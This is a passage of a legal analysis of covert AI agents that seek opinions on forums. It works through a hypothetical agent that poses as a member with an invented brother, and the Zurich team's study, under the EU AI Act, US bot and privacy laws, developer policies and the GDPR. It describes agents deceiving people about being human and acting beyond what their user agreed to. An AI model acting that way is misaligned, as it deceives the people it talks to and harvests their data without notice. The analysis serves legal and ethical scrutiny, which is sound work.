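Article 50(1) doesn't apply when a person does the communicating and AI only helps with the wording, as when a customer service employee uses a drafting tool. The European Commission anticipated that companies might abuse this exception, so the mere possibility that a human could step in does not remove the duty to disclose. AI-written messages need a disclosure unless humans have properly reviewed them and sent them "as the main interlocutors".

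A design like the Zurich team's would probably need a disclosure today, unless it qualified as research. A member of that team read every reply before it was posted, but AI models wrote and selected the replies, and the person forum members thought they were talking to did not exist. Approving a message does not obviously make someone the main party to the conversation, though the human review makes the case less clear-cut than that of an agent that posts unsupervised.

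Suppose an employee posts the two letters from her own account, reads the replies, and writes back herself with an AI's help. Article 50(1) probably doesn't apply, even if she has no brother, because she is the main interlocutor. She would still have deceived the 800 people who answered.

An operator that relies on human review should therefore record what its reviewers changed or rejected. A log of 800 approvals made two seconds apart would suggest that the review existed only to avoid the disclosure.

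### The exclusion for scientific research

The AI Act does not cover systems built and used solely for scientific research. The European Commission gives an example close to covert elicitation, in which researchers build a system to test whether people can tell an AI from a human in a spoken conversation. Telling participants that the system is an AI would defeat the purpose of the study, and the researchers do not have to do so. If they also put the system into service for something else, the duty to disclose applies to it.

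A university team that built the letter agent only to study how people give advice could probably rely on this exclusion, but research ethics and data protection law would still apply. It is not entirely clear which tools the exclusion covers. The Zurich team built its own system around general-purpose models, and such a system could plausibly count as specifically developed for research. A ready-made commercial agent is harder to fit within the exclusion, because its provider developed it for customers in general.

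Another exclusion, which may interest companies more, covers research, testing and development before a system goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. A firm that tries out its unreleased letter agent on 800 members of a real forum is testing in real-world conditions. It could not easily use the exclusion for scientific research either, since it is also developing a product.

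Suppose, however, that a genuine research project ends and a product team asks for the data. The Commission says that the disclosure duties apply if people use the system's *outputs* for other purposes. The agent's posts are outputs, but the 800 answers are not, because people wrote them. Training a commercial reward model on the answers would therefore not clearly create a duty to disclose, and the conversations would be over anyway. But this commercial use could still be evidence about the project's original purpose. If the operator had always meant to use the answers in a product, research was never the sole purpose, and the agent should have identified itself from its first post. Grant applications, internal emails and the date of the product team's first request would help a reviewer decide what the operator intended.

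### American laws on undisclosed bots

The United States has no general equivalent of Article 50(1). California's older bot law, *Business and Professions Code section 17941*, covers bots that communicate online with people in California. It prohibits using a bot with intent to mislead a person about its artificial identity in order to knowingly deceive them about the content of the communication, if the aim is to encourage a commercial purchase or sale or to influence a vote. Someone who discloses the bot clearly and conspicuously is not liable.

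The law doesn't apply to the letter agent, because the agent is trying to get advice, not a sale or a vote. This is true even though the operator might well intend to mislead people about the agent's identity, and the invented brother might count as deception about the content. The law could apply if the agent thanked each respondent and recommended the operator's letter-writing app. An agent that asked voters to choose between two campaign letters would be a harder case, since the letters could influence votes while the operator measured which one people preferred.

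The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 410* (2025), which would have widened this law, stalled in committee in August 2025. California passed a law on customer service chatbots in September 2026. The law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026), forbids businesses with more than $500 million in annual revenue from representing such a chatbot as human. They must also disclose the chatbot if it is likely to mislead a reasonable person. Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 for a first violation and $10,000 for each later one, but customers can't sue under the law. Forum members who advise a stranger are not receiving customer service, so this law would not help them either.

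Other American rules differ in what triggers them:

- New Jersey has a law that, like California's, concerns bots that knowingly deceive consumers in online commercial transactions, according to Cooley's *AI Chatbots at the Crossroads* (2025).
- Maine does not require proof of intent. The Maine Legislature's *Required disclosure of use of artificial intelligence chatbot* (2025) applies when a chatbot might mislead a reasonable consumer into thinking it is human, but only in trade and commerce with that consumer.
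- Utah makes disclosure depend, in ordinary consumer dealings, on whether the consumer clearly asks. Wiley Connect's *State Chatbot Laws Are Moving From Transparency to Risk Management* explains that the state demands a prominent notice without any request in higher-risk dealings with regulated occupations, such as those involving health or legal services.
- The Federal Trade Commission Act applies in commercial settings across the country. DLA Piper (2026) explains that a company must disclose a chatbot under this Act if its presence is unexpected and likely to affect a consumer's choice of a product or conduct regarding it.

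All of these rules protect people as consumers, but the members in the letter example are closer to unpaid suppliers. A company that tests drafts for its product is acting for commercial reasons, but the deception affects whether people give advice, not what they buy. A state attorney general could still argue that the practice is unfair or deceptive. Cooley mentions that risk for undisclosed bots generally, but doubts the merits of such claims.

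*Chatbot Laws* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) counts eleven states that had passed laws on conversational or companion chatbots by June 2026, with a twelfth, Hawaii, about to follow. All twelve laws require some disclosure that the user is talking to an AI. Connecticut and Washington also require reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from claiming to be human, even when someone asks it directly. Most of the laws take effect in 2027, but sources disagree about Connecticut's. Wiley Connect gives 1 October 2026, while Eichen and Leong give 1 January 2027.

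However, these laws regulate companies that make a chatbot available to users. The broadest versions, in Colorado, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska, cover any conversational AI service that is open to the public and mainly simulates human conversation. The 120 people who exchanged private messages with the letter agent had something like a chatbot conversation, but they never chose to use the operator's service, and only a generous reading of the laws would count them as its users. An agent that only seeks advice is therefore likely to fall outside the American disclosure laws, even if it completely deceives people.

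### What AI developers forbid

Developers' own rules can cover cases that the law does not. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* forbids the people and companies that use its models to present the models' output as human-made, or to use it with intent to convince someone that they are talking to a person. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks such documents, records the same clause in the version of 11 May 2026.

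This clause applies even when no sale or vote is involved. It also covers text that a human checks before posting, so a Zurich-style operator that escaped Article 50(1) through human review would still break Anthropic's rules. It is less certain whether a bare question about two letters would break them, because the clause depends on what the operator intended. The same policy prohibits collecting or soliciting private information, including health data, without permission, so collecting the 60 answers that mention health could be a separate breach, at least where people gave the details in private. For agents, Anthropic's *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy* prohibits tracking people's online activity without notice or consent. It also prohibits compiling profiles based on protected attributes, which is close to what the Zurich team did with members' posting histories.

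Anthropic sets expectations for its models as well as its customers. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants Claude to behave, includes a clause quoted in thezvi's *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*. The clause prohibits Claude from deceiving the human into thinking they are talking with a person, and from denying that it is an AI to a user who sincerely wants to know. A forum member is not a "user" in the ordinary sense, so the ban on deceiving "the human" protects the 800 forum members more clearly than the ban on denial does.

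OpenAI gives its customers more control over what the model says. OpenAI (2025) instructs its models not to mislead users, developers or third parties by default in the Model Spec, its public description of how they should behave. The rule covers deliberately withholding important information as well as lying, so it could apply even to an agent that posts the two letters without claiming to be anyone. But an explicit instruction from a developer or user can override it. In one of OpenAI's examples, a company tells a bot named Fred to deflect questions about which model it runs on, and OpenAI treats the evasive answer as correct. OpenAI adds that using a model's output to mislead others may violate its usage policies. This paragraph describes the rule as it stood in October 2025. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe revisions in December 2025 and August 2026 but don't mention a change to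 the rule.

Under OpenAI's rules, the source of the deception therefore matters a great deal. If a customer asks only for a good letter, nobody has overridden the default honesty rule, and an agent that invents a brother in a forum post is misbehaving. If the operator's settings file tells the agent to write as a member, that instruction may override the rule, and the usage policies become the main safeguard. The agent's log should show which happened if it includes the instructions as well as the conversation.

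These documents describe intended behaviour, and OpenAI acknowledges that its production models do not yet fully match the Model Spec. An operator can also avoid both companies' terms by running another developer's freely downloadable model on its own computers. That would not avoid Article 50 of the AI Act, because the Act's exemption for open-source systems does not cover that article.

Another OpenAI principle, in place since September 2025, is that its agents should take only actions that the user has explicitly or implicitly agreed to. This applies to the unplanned version of the letter example even if the agent is honest about being an AI, because someone who asks for help with a letter to a brother has hardly agreed to have 800 strangers read the drafts.

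## Finding a lawful basis under European data protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, applies whether or not the AI Act required the agent to identify itself. An operator that broke no disclosure rule may therefore still have no right to keep the 800 answers. A data protection officer, who advises an organisation on this law, would first ask whether the answers are personal data and who is responsible for them, then check what the operator told people, and finally consider which legal ground it could use. When an agent gathers opinions covertly, most of the legal problems come from the missing notice, partly because it also undermines the legal grounds.

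### Whether pseudonymous answers are personal data

Most members of an advice forum post under invented names, but the GDPR usually still covers their answers. It applies if the controller or someone else could identify the person by "means reasonably likely to be used", a phrase that a Council of the EU working paper on pseudonymised data also relies on. A username links an answer to everything else the person has posted from that account, and the Zurich team's software inferred ages, ethnicities and locations from such posting histories.

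An answer also relates to the person who wrote it, because it expresses what that person thinks. The Court of Justice took this view in *EDPS v SRB* (2025), a case about comments that shareholders and creditors of a failed bank had sent to an EU agency. The agency replaced the names with codes and passed the comments to a consultancy. The Court held that coded comments are not necessarily personal data for a recipient who cannot realistically identify who wrote them. But the agency's duty to inform people depended on whether the agency itself could identify them when it collected the comments. By the same reasoning, a developer who receives only two letters and a column of choices may hold no personal data, while the operator that collected the answers does.

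Deleting the usernames may not make the answers anonymous. Anyone can paste a sentence from one of the 680 public answers into a search engine and find the original post. The 120 private messages don't turn up in a search, but people tend to reveal more in private, and mentions of a sister, an illness and a date may be enough to identify someone. A row that records only "chose A" is probably anonymous once the operator has destroyed every link to the log, and so is the total of 440 out of 800. But reducing the answers to this form is itself a use of personal data, and it doesn't change how the operator got them.

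Operators outside Europe have a stronger argument that the GDPR doesn't apply to them than that the AI Act doesn't. Without an establishment in the EU, they fall under the GDPR only if they offer goods or services to people there or monitor those people's behaviour. Putting one question about a letter to whoever happens to read it may count as neither, but profiling people from their last 100 posts looks much more like monitoring.

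### Who is the controller when the agent chose the question

The controller, who decides why and how to process the data, has to be a person or an organisation, so an AI agent can't be one. If an agent consults a forum without being told to, the obvious candidate is the operator, because it set the goal, gave the agent an account and web access, and left the intermediate steps open.

An operator that never decided to collect anyone's opinions may still be the controller, the party that decides why and how personal data is processed. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's national regulators, gives a relevant example in its *Guidelines 1/2026 on processing of personal data for scientific research purposes* (2026). A business school designs a study of shoppers and hires a loyalty-card company to carry it out. The school is the controller although it never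 sees any personal data. However, the school knew what the company would collect, whereas an operator whose agent collects opinions without being told to may find out weeks later from the log. The operator's responsibility before it reads the log is open to argument. Once it has read the log and decided to keep the answers for training, it has plainly decided why and how to process them.

There may be more than one controller. A company that hosts the underlying model is usually a processor, which means it handles data on someone else's instructions. If it keeps a copy of the conversations to improve its own models, it becomes a controller for that copy. The parties should write down who is responsible for what; otherwise, a respondent who wants an answer could be sent from one to the other.

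### An agent that works for a private person

Suppose a man really has an estranged brother, and his own agent posts the two drafts of his letter. The GDPR exempts a private person's "purely personal or household activity", and its preamble mentions social networking as an example. He could probably read the replies, choose a letter and delete the rest without any duties under the GDPR.

However, the Court of Justice reads the household exemption narrowly. It refused it to a Swedish parish volunteer who described her colleagues on a public website (*Lindqvist*, 2003), and to a Czech homeowner whose security camera also filmed the street (*Ryneš*, 2014). A man who publishes the 800 replies as a dataset, or gives them to an AI developer, would also fall outside the exemption.

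The exemption also covers only him. According to the preamble, the GDPR still applies to companies that provide the means for other people's personal activities. If the company behind his agent stores the replies and trains on them, it needs its own lawful basis and must give the respondents its own notice.

### Why it matters whom the data came from

Article 13 of the GDPR applies when a controller collects data from the person concerned. At the time of collection, the controller must tell that person who it is, why it wants the data, what its legal basis is, who will receive the data, how long it will keep the data and what rights the person has. Article 14 applies when the controller gets the data from another source. The required information is similar, but the controller usually has up to a month to provide it.

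Articles 13 and 14 differ much more in their exceptions. Under Article 13, a controller can skip the notice only if the person already has the information. Article 14 also excuses a controller when giving notice is impossible, would take disproportionate effort, or would seriously impair the research. The EDPB accepts that this last exception can justify "covert research". In its example, researchers study reports of suspected child abuse that teachers, doctors and police officers sent to social services. The researchers don't have to tell the alleged abusers, who would object, making the study impossible. They still need safeguards such as ethical review, and they should either publish information about the project or tell people individually once that no longer endangers the research.

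A team that wants to use an undisclosed agent would prefer Article 14. The Court of Justice's December 2025 ruling in case C-422/24, about body cameras worn by ticket inspectors in Stockholm, made that article very difficult for such a team to rely on. *ECJ Clarifies GDPR Information Duties for Body Cameras in Public Transport* (Pingen, 2026) explains that the cameras recorded continuously and overwrote the footage after a short time unless someone saved it. The Swedish privacy authority had fined the transport company for telling passengers too little. The company argued that Article 14 applied because it had collected the data indirectly.

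According to the Court of Justice of the EU's press release *GDPR* (2025), direct collection does not require that the person "knowingly provide data" or take "any particular action", so observing someone is enough. Article 14 applies when the controller is not in direct contact with the person and obtains the data from another source.

Each of the 800 forum members wrote a reply to the agent, which is a far more active role than standing in front of a camera. They did not know a company was collecting their answers, but the Court does not require them to know. Article 13 therefore applies, and it has no exception for studies that a notice would ruin.

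One collection can involve both articles:

| Data | Source | Article | Exception for covert research |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 800 answers | The respondents, in reply to the agent | 13 | No |
| What the woman wrote about her sister | The woman, not the sister | 14 | Possible |
| Older threads copied from the forum | The forum | 14 | Possible |
| Profiles inferred from posting histories | The controller's own analysis | 14 | Possible |

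The last row follows from the EDPB's view that data a controller generates during research do not come directly from the person. Strangely, this means that researchers in a study like Zurich's could at least argue for an exception for the copied posts and the guessed ethnicities, which many members would find the most intrusive part, but not for the replies people sent to the AI accounts. A practical reason for the difference is that a controller already talking to someone can easily inform them, while a controller with an old archive often can't.

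The notice can be short. The Court allows a controller to put the most important information on a warning sign and the rest somewhere easy to reach. The EDPB describes interviewers who explain the main points by phone and refer people to a website for details. An agent could do the same in a forum post with a few sentences and a link, though it could then hardly pass as a peer.

National law may exempt academics from some GDPR duties. Article 23 lets member states restrict the duty to inform for important public aims, and Article 85 requires them to make exemptions for academic expression where these are necessary for freedom of expression. The exemptions vary by country. A university that relies on one should be able to name the provision, because an ethics committee's approval does not replace a legal exemption.

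### Consent

A controller also needs one of the six legal grounds in Article 6. Three do not apply, because the 800 answers are not needed to perform a contract with the respondents, meet a legal duty or protect someone's life. The remaining grounds are consent, legitimate interests and public interest.

Consent can't be the lawful basis here. Under the GDPR it must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and people must know at least who the controller is and what it wants the data for. The philosophers' disagreement over whether deceived people consent has no counterpart in the GDPR. None of the 800 knew that an operator existed, so none of them consented, including those who wouldn't have minded.

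Researchers sometimes use "broad consent", in which people agree to an area of research before anyone has planned the individual projects. The EDPB permits this if the area is reasonably well defined ("scientific research" is too vague) and extra safeguards make up for the missing detail. Such safeguards include a website or newsletter about new projects, an expiry date for the consent, and an independent body that reviews each proposal. Researchers can also ask for consent again for each new project, which the EDPB calls dynamic consent. Both methods help researchers who don't yet know how they will use the data, but only if respondents know that researchers are involved.

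Agreeing to take part in a study is separate from agreeing to the use of one's data, even if both appear on the same form. The European Data Protection Board wants people to be able to tell the two requests apart. In its example, a university recruits folk-music fans for a survey on musical taste through an advertisement on a music platform, explains the main points before they download the survey app, and asks them to tick a separate box about their data.

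### Legitimate interests

Companies that train AI models usually rely on legitimate interests as their lawful basis, because it doesn't require consent. The controller must have a legitimate interest, need the data to pursue it, and show that the interests and rights of the people concerned do not outweigh it.

A letter-writing company would probably pass the first step, because its interest in writing better letters is lawful. In a 2024 case about a Dutch tennis association that sold members' data to sponsors, the Court of Justice accepted that a commercial interest can qualify if it is lawful.

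It is harder for the company to show that it needed to collect the data this way. It could have asked openly, paid a panel, or recorded people's choices without their usernames and life stories. The company might answer that people ignore bots, which may well be true, but a slower or more expensive method can still be a reasonable alternative.

In *Mousse* (2025), the Court considered a French railway company that made customers choose between "Monsieur" and "Madame" when they bought tickets. It held that a company can't treat data as necessary for a legitimate interest if it failed to tell customers about that interest when it collected the data. The operator didn't tell the 800 people about its interest, so on this reasoning it can't rely on legitimate interest, regardless of how its interest weighs against theirs.

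The weighing of interests would also go badly for the operator. It depends heavily on people's reasonable expectations, and the respondents expected a member with a family problem to read their advice. An instruction to pose as a member would be evidence that the operator knew this. The EDPB suggests consulting organisations that represent the people concerned, which on a forum could mean the moderators. It also gives considerable weight to genuine research, and it counts safeguards in the controller's favour only if they go beyond what the GDPR requires.

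Legitimate interests could plausibly still be a lawful basis for copying public posts. The EDPB gives the example of a private institute that analyses the risks, adopts safeguards, and then collects public social media posts to study how people write a dialect. The institute's staff did not need to pose as speakers of the dialect to collect the posts.

### Public interest

A public university would normally start with a different ground, a task in the public interest, which must have a basis in EU or national law. The EDPB lists provisions in Finland, France, Iceland, Italy and Sweden that are meant to provide this basis for research, and notes that such a law may authorise research in a field without prescribing the methods. Private institutes can also use this ground if the law covers them. A company that wants better letters for its app cannot use it, because it has no such task.

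A Finnish or Swedish university that ran the letter study might have a lawful basis even though the company has none, provided that it needed the data and collected them proportionately. It would still have to give the respondents an Article 13 notice. It would also have to process their data fairly, which is hard to reconcile with an invented brother. It could not rely on legitimate interests, because the GDPR does not let public authorities use that basis when carrying out their tasks.

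### The 60 answers that mention health

Article 9 prohibits the use of data about health, religion, political opinions, sexual orientation and a few other matters unless a specific exception applies, and the controller needs that exception in addition to a ground under Article 6. The prohibition also covers facts that someone could deduce from an answer, so "while I was on the ward" may count as health data, as a diagnosis would. The operator should also check the other 740 answers for such data, because people who give advice about estranged brothers may well explain that their own family cut them off over religion or because they are gay.

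In a 2023 ruling against Meta, the Court of Justice held that if a controller collects sensitive and ordinary data together and can't separate them at the time, the prohibition on processing sensitive data covers the whole set. This could apply to an agent that logs every reply in full, although 800 separate messages are easier to sort than the browsing data in Meta's case.

Explicit consent is unavailable for the same reason as ordinary consent. An operator is most likely to try the exception for data that people have "manifestly made public" themselves. The person must have intended, by a clear affirmative action, to make the information accessible to the general public. The EDPB calls this a high threshold. It tells researchers to check a platform's settings and make sure that users themselves chose to make their posts public.

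Private messages can't meet this test. The woman who mentioned her treatment for depression chose to write to one account rather than post in the thread. Even if she had discussed her depression publicly last year, that wouldn't make everything else she says about it public.

The law is less clear on public answers. The operator could argue that people who describe their illness in an open thread know that strangers will read it, and that lying about who is asking doesn't change who can read the answer. This is a reasonable reading, since the test concerns the audience. A respondent could reply that the exception depends on a free choice to publish, and that they answered because a fictional brother pleaded for help. The EDPB's discussion doesn't cover deception. Exceptions to Article 9 are read strictly, and a cautious officer would not rely on this one. Even if the exception applied, it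 would lift only the Article 9 prohibition, and the operator would still have given no notice and have no ground under Article 6.

Some answers may also mention other people's health. A respondent can't make a relative's illness public on the relative's behalf. The EDPB gives the similar example of a photo posted by a friend.

The remaining route is national research law. Article 9 lets member states authorise the use of sensitive data for research, with safeguards, and Denmark, Germany and Sweden, among others, have done so. These laws might help a university use the 60 answers, but they won't help an operator whose project is not research.

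### Whether training a commercial model is research

Research status brings real advantages under the GDPR: more weight in the balancing test, longer storage, easier reuse. Companies therefore have a reason to describe product work as research. The EDPB lists six factors, and a project that meets them all is presumed to be scientific research. One that meets only some can still qualify, but the controller has to show why. Here is how a letter company that trains a reward model on the 800 answers might fare:

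- Methodical approach: possible, if there was a research plan and not merely an instruction in a settings file.
- Ethical standards: doubtful, since these include respect for people's autonomy and consent to take part, and nobody reviewed the deception.
- Verifiability and transparency: unlikely if the company keeps its data and results to itself.
- Autonomy and independence: unlikely if a product manager chose the question and decides what to publish.
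- Contribution to society's knowledge and wellbeing: weak if the only aim is a better app, although a commercial aim alongside it is allowed.
- Potential to add to scientific knowledge: conceivable, since little is known about how people choose between apologies.

In one of the EDPB's examples, a start-up and a university study bias in generative AI. The start-up's funder requires established methods, ethical review and public results, and the partners publish a peer-reviewed paper. The EDPB counts this as research even though the start-up may use the results commercially. In another example, a retailer analyses its online customers to plan its marketing, which does not count as research. A company that quietly trains a reward model on forum answers is much more like the retailer, however sophisticated its machine learning.

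The April 2026 text is a consultation version on which the EDPB (2026) invited comments until 25 June. The factors and examples could change in the final version, so anyone who relies on a particular paragraph should check whether the Board has since adopted one.

### Using the answers for something new

Under the GDPR, a controller may not reuse personal data for a purpose incompatible with the original one, but further use for research is presumed to be compatible. A dialect institute, for instance, could later use posts it had collected to develop a spelling app for a second study without checking whether the new purpose is compatible.

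The presumption doesn't apply in reverse. If a university team collected the 800 answers for a study and a product team now wants them for a commercial model, someone has to compare the two purposes, considering how closely they are linked, the setting in which people gave the data, how sensitive the data are, how the new use could affect them, and what safeguards exist. Private advice that people gave to a supposed fellow member, some of it about illness, does badly on nearly all of these factors.

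The presumption of compatibility also doesn't fix a lack of legal ground for the original collection. An operator might collect answers covertly for a product, find that it has no legal ground, and give the answers to a university as research data. Neither party would need to test compatibility, but the EDPB still expects each of them to have a lawful ground, and the operator has none to pass on to the university.

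A controller must also tell people about a new purpose early enough for them to react before the processing begins. The EDPB warns controllers that expect to reuse data for research not to delete contact details and then claim they can't reach anyone. In the letter example, this excuse would be especially weak because the log contains every respondent's username and the agent has already exchanged private messages with 120 of them.

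### What the Digital Omnibus could change

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR as part of its Digital Omnibus package, COM(2025) 837. The European Parliament and the Council of the EU must both approve the proposal. Three of the proposed changes are relevant to covert elicitation.

The Commission wanted to narrow the definition of personal data, which might have put some holders of coded answers outside the GDPR. In March, *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, reported that a draft from the member states in the Council had dropped this change and a new definition of scientific research. The Council announced its final negotiating position on 21 October in *Digital rulebook* (2026). According to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, that position keeps the existing definition of personal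 data.

The Council changed its position on AI training. The Commission had proposed an Article 88c that would let developers rely on legitimate interests for AI. In April, Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* reported that the member states opposed it, but the October text contains a successor, Article 88bis. In *AI*, the privacy campaign group noyb argues that this article would treat AI companies' interests as overriding by default, even for data from people who were never their customers. White describes the same part of the text more mildly, as clarifying the lawful ground while maintaining safeguards, and adds that the Council would also allow some use of sensitive data in training. If noyb is right, the weighing of interests that now counts strongly against the letter company could come out in its favour, though the company would still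 have to explain why it gave no notice.

The Commission's proposal included a research exception to Article 13, for cases in which a notice would seriously impair the study. This is the least noticed idea but could matter most, because it would remove the main legal obstacle for genuine researchers who want to gather opinions covertly, though not for product teams. Anyone planning such a study should check whether the final text includes this exception.

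No final text is close. Members of the Parliament have tabled more than 1,000 amendments, according to GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking*. *Digital Omnibus*, a December 2026 notice from the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv, reports that the Parliament has paused its negotiations after a split in its largest group, the EPP. The Parliament needs a position before it and the Council can begin talks. For now, the existing GDPR governs any answers that an agent collects.

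### Where UK law differs

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU and amended it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose main data protection provisions took effect in February 2026. The basic analysis of the letter example is the same under UK law, including the need for a notice when an agent collects answers directly.

British law defines research more broadly than EU law. The Act covers any research that "can reasonably be described as scientific", whether commercial or not, which is a looser test than the EDPB's six factors. The Act also expressly provides for broad consent to an area of research. A company's serious study of how people judge letters might qualify as research under British law but have difficulty qualifying under EU law. Ordinary product testing would be unlikely to qualify under either.

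The Act also added a research exception to Article 13. A controller need not tell people about a later research use of their data if doing so would be impossible or take disproportionate effort, but the exception doesn't remove the duty to inform them when the data is collected. The Act also created a list of "recognised" legitimate interests, for which a controller can skip the balancing test. The list includes preventing crime and protecting vulnerable people, but not training AI models.

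An older British exemption, in the Data Protection Act 2018, could be more useful to academics. It lets a controller skip the Article 13 notice for academic work intended for publication. The controller must reasonably believe that publication is in the public interest and that giving the notice would be incompatible with the academic purpose. A university could try this argument if it planned to publish its letter study, but the exemption would not be open to a company that wanted the answers for its reward model.

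## United States privacy law and platform rules

Under the GDPR, a company needs a legal basis to keep the 800 answers in the invented example. The United States has no general data protection law, so an American company can usually keep them unless a specific rule forbids it. Whether a rule forbids it depends on who collected the answers, where the respondents live, and whether they wrote in public. The website that hosts the conversation has its own rules, which are sometimes stricter than the law.

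### What the FTC must prove

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits unfair or deceptive practices in commerce. In a policy statement on deception, the FTC (1983), the agency that enforces the Act, set out three elements of a case:

- A statement, omission or practice is likely to mislead people.
- A person acting reasonably in the circumstances would understand it in the misleading way.
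- The deception is material, meaning that it is likely to affect people's conduct or decisions about a product or service.

The first two elements should be easy to prove against the letter agent. The FTC does not have to show that any of the 800 people believed in the brother. It also presumes that an interpretation is reasonable if the company intended it, so an instruction to write like a member would help the FTC's case. The case against the bare question is less clear. An omission can mislead by leaving a reasonable belief uncorrected, but the FTC says that not all omissions are deceptive.

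Materiality is harder to prove when people give advice than when they buy something. The FTC could cite older cases in which it found deception because salespeople misstated why they were first contacting customers, but those contacts were meant to end in a sale. Its 2019 case against the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica is closer to this one. An app asked Facebook users to take a personality survey and falsely told them it would not collect their names. Like the 800, those users were supplying data, but they knew they were taking a survey. A case against the letter company is therefore possible but far from certain.

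The materiality problem would mostly disappear if the agent also recommended the company's letter-writing app, because the post would then be a disguised advertisement. The FTC (2016) covers such advertisements in a separate statement, which is limited to commercial speech.

Respondents can't sue under Section 5, and the FTC generally can't fine a company for a first deception offence. The agency usually seeks an order that restricts the company for years, and some orders have required companies to delete models. Most universities fall outside the FTC's authority, which mainly covers for-profit businesses.

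### State privacy laws and public posts

Nearly two dozen states have general consumer privacy laws, according to Law360's *House Panel Spars Over Who Benefits From Draft Privacy Bill*. More will take effect in Oklahoma, Louisiana and Alabama in 2027 and in Vermont in 2028, as Quinlan (2026) reports in *Federal privacy law highly unlikely in 2026*. Delaware has amended its law to make businesses investigate third parties they give personal data to and document what they find. An operator that passed the 800 answers to an AI developer could have to investigate that developer.

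Many operators are too small for these laws to apply. California's law covers for-profit businesses that meet at least one of three tests: annual revenue above $25 million (adjusted for inflation); buying, selling or sharing the data of at least 100,000 people or households a year; or earning at least half their revenue from selling or sharing data. A start-up with 800 forum answers would probably meet none of them, but a large AI company would meet the first. Virginia's law also depends on how many residents' data a company handles.

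California's definition of personal information includes aliases and account names, so pseudonymous answers can qualify. It also mentions AI systems that can output personal information. A model that could reproduce the woman's message about her depression might therefore contain her personal information, even after the company deleted the log.

However, the law exempts "publicly available" information. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 435* (2026), an unsuccessful attempt to narrow this exemption, sets out the current text. Apart from government records, it covers two kinds of information:

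- information that a business reasonably believes the person, or widely distributed media, lawfully made available to the general public;
- information from someone to whom the person disclosed it, if the person did not restrict it to a specific audience.

The 680 public answers fit the first description, despite the invented brother. The exemption also applies to sensitive information, so it covers public answers that mention health.

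California's exemption used to be narrower. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 435 (Wahab)* (2026) explains that in 2018 it covered only government records, and only for uses compatible with the reason for making them public. Legislators dropped the compatibility condition in 2019, and voters added the two further categories in 2020. The analysis criticises the assumption that people lose all privacy interest in anything they expose to others, a criticism that also follows from Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity.

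California's attorney general concluded in 2022 that an inference a business makes to build a profile can be personal information even if the facts behind it were public. A company that inferred members' ethnicity from their old comments, as the Zurich team did, might therefore have legal duties regarding the inferences but not the comments.

### Whether a private reply is publicly available

The 120 private messages don't fit the first category, because their senders never made them available to the general public. An operator might argue that the second category covers the woman's treatment, because she disclosed it to the agent's account and didn't ask the account's owner to keep it secret.

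This argument is weak. Sending a private message instead of posting in the public thread restricts the audience to one person. The category also seems to concern information that a business gets from somebody else. If it covered whatever people send to the business directly, nearly every private message to a company would be exempt. But supporters of the bill feared that businesses would make such arguments, and Consumer Reports' *CR Support Letter for SB 435 Assembly Privacy* (2026) calls the exemption ambiguous. The bill would have deleted the second category, but an Assembly committee held the bill on 13 August 2026, so the category remains law.

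The sender's false belief matters more under another part of the law. California treats the contents of mail, email and text messages as sensitive unless the business was the "intended recipient". The woman meant to write to a fellow member, not a company, so she could argue that the operator was not the intended recipient. The operator would reply that she chose to write to its account and the message reached it. A forum's private message also may not count as a text message, although the California Privacy Protection Agency (2026) describes the category simply as the contents of messages.

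If a covered business received these messages, it should have told the senders, at or before collection, what it was collecting and why. It would also generally need consent to use the messages for a purpose the senders wouldn't reasonably expect. Senders can ask for deletion, opt out of the sale of their data and limit the use of sensitive information, but they are unlikely to use these rights if they don't know that a company has their messages.

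Health details in the private messages may trigger stricter rules. Many state laws require consent before a covered company uses such data. Washington's My Health My Data Act has no minimum company size, and people can sue under it. A start-up too small to be covered by California's general privacy law could still be liable in Washington for keeping one message about depression.

### Whether the agent is a party to the conversation

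Federal wiretap law generally lets a party to a conversation record it, unless they record it to commit a crime or a civil wrong such as fraud. The relevant party is presumably the operator, as with the GDPR's controller, since the operator's account received the messages. Deception by the operator doesn't necessarily change this. In a 2015 case about Google's tracking cookies, a federal appeals court held that the intended recipient of a communication is a party to it even if they obtained it by deceit.

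California and several other states require everyone's consent to record certain private conversations. Two criminal cases suggest that these laws offer little protection for written messages. In *State v. Townsend* (2002), a detective in Washington State posed online as a 13-year-old girl. The state's Supreme Court considered the defendant's messages private, but held that he had implicitly consented to the recording because he knew the recipient's computer would store them. In *People v. Nakai* (2010), a California appeals court held that a man could not reasonably expect his online chat with a decoy to be confidential. The woman in the letter example also knew her message would leave a copy, though she was wrong about who would have it.

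The company that hosts the agent's language model is in a weaker legal position than the operator, because it may be a third party listening in. California courts disagree about when a service provider counts as a third party. Some treat the provider as a tool of its customer, like a tape recorder, while others consider whether it *could* use the messages for its own purposes. In 2025, a federal judge applied the second test in *Ambriz v. Google* and let a lawsuit over an AI customer service tool continue because Google could allegedly use callers' conversations to improve its own models. A hosting company that reserves the right to train on the agent's conversations could face the same claim.

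California allows damages of $5,000 per violation, so the 120 private respondents could recover $600,000 if all of them lived there and each proved one violation. The public thread creates no comparable risk because federal wiretap law exempts communications that are readily accessible to the general public.

### Answers from children

The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) requires commercial websites and online services to get a parent's verifiable consent before they collect personal information from a child under 13. It applies if the service is directed to children or if the company running it actually knows it is collecting a child's information. Prompting a child to submit information counts as collection, so a question from an agent could qualify.

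It is less clear whether an agent that posts on somebody else's forum is an "online service". The FTC's rule covers a service that knowingly collects information from users of another company's child-directed site, so it could cover an agent that questioned members of a children's gaming forum. On a general advice forum, the company running the agent normally has no duty to investigate ages. But if a reply begins "I'm eleven and my brother won't talk to me either", an employee who reads it in the log knows the child's age. It is an open question whether the company already knew when only its software had read the message.

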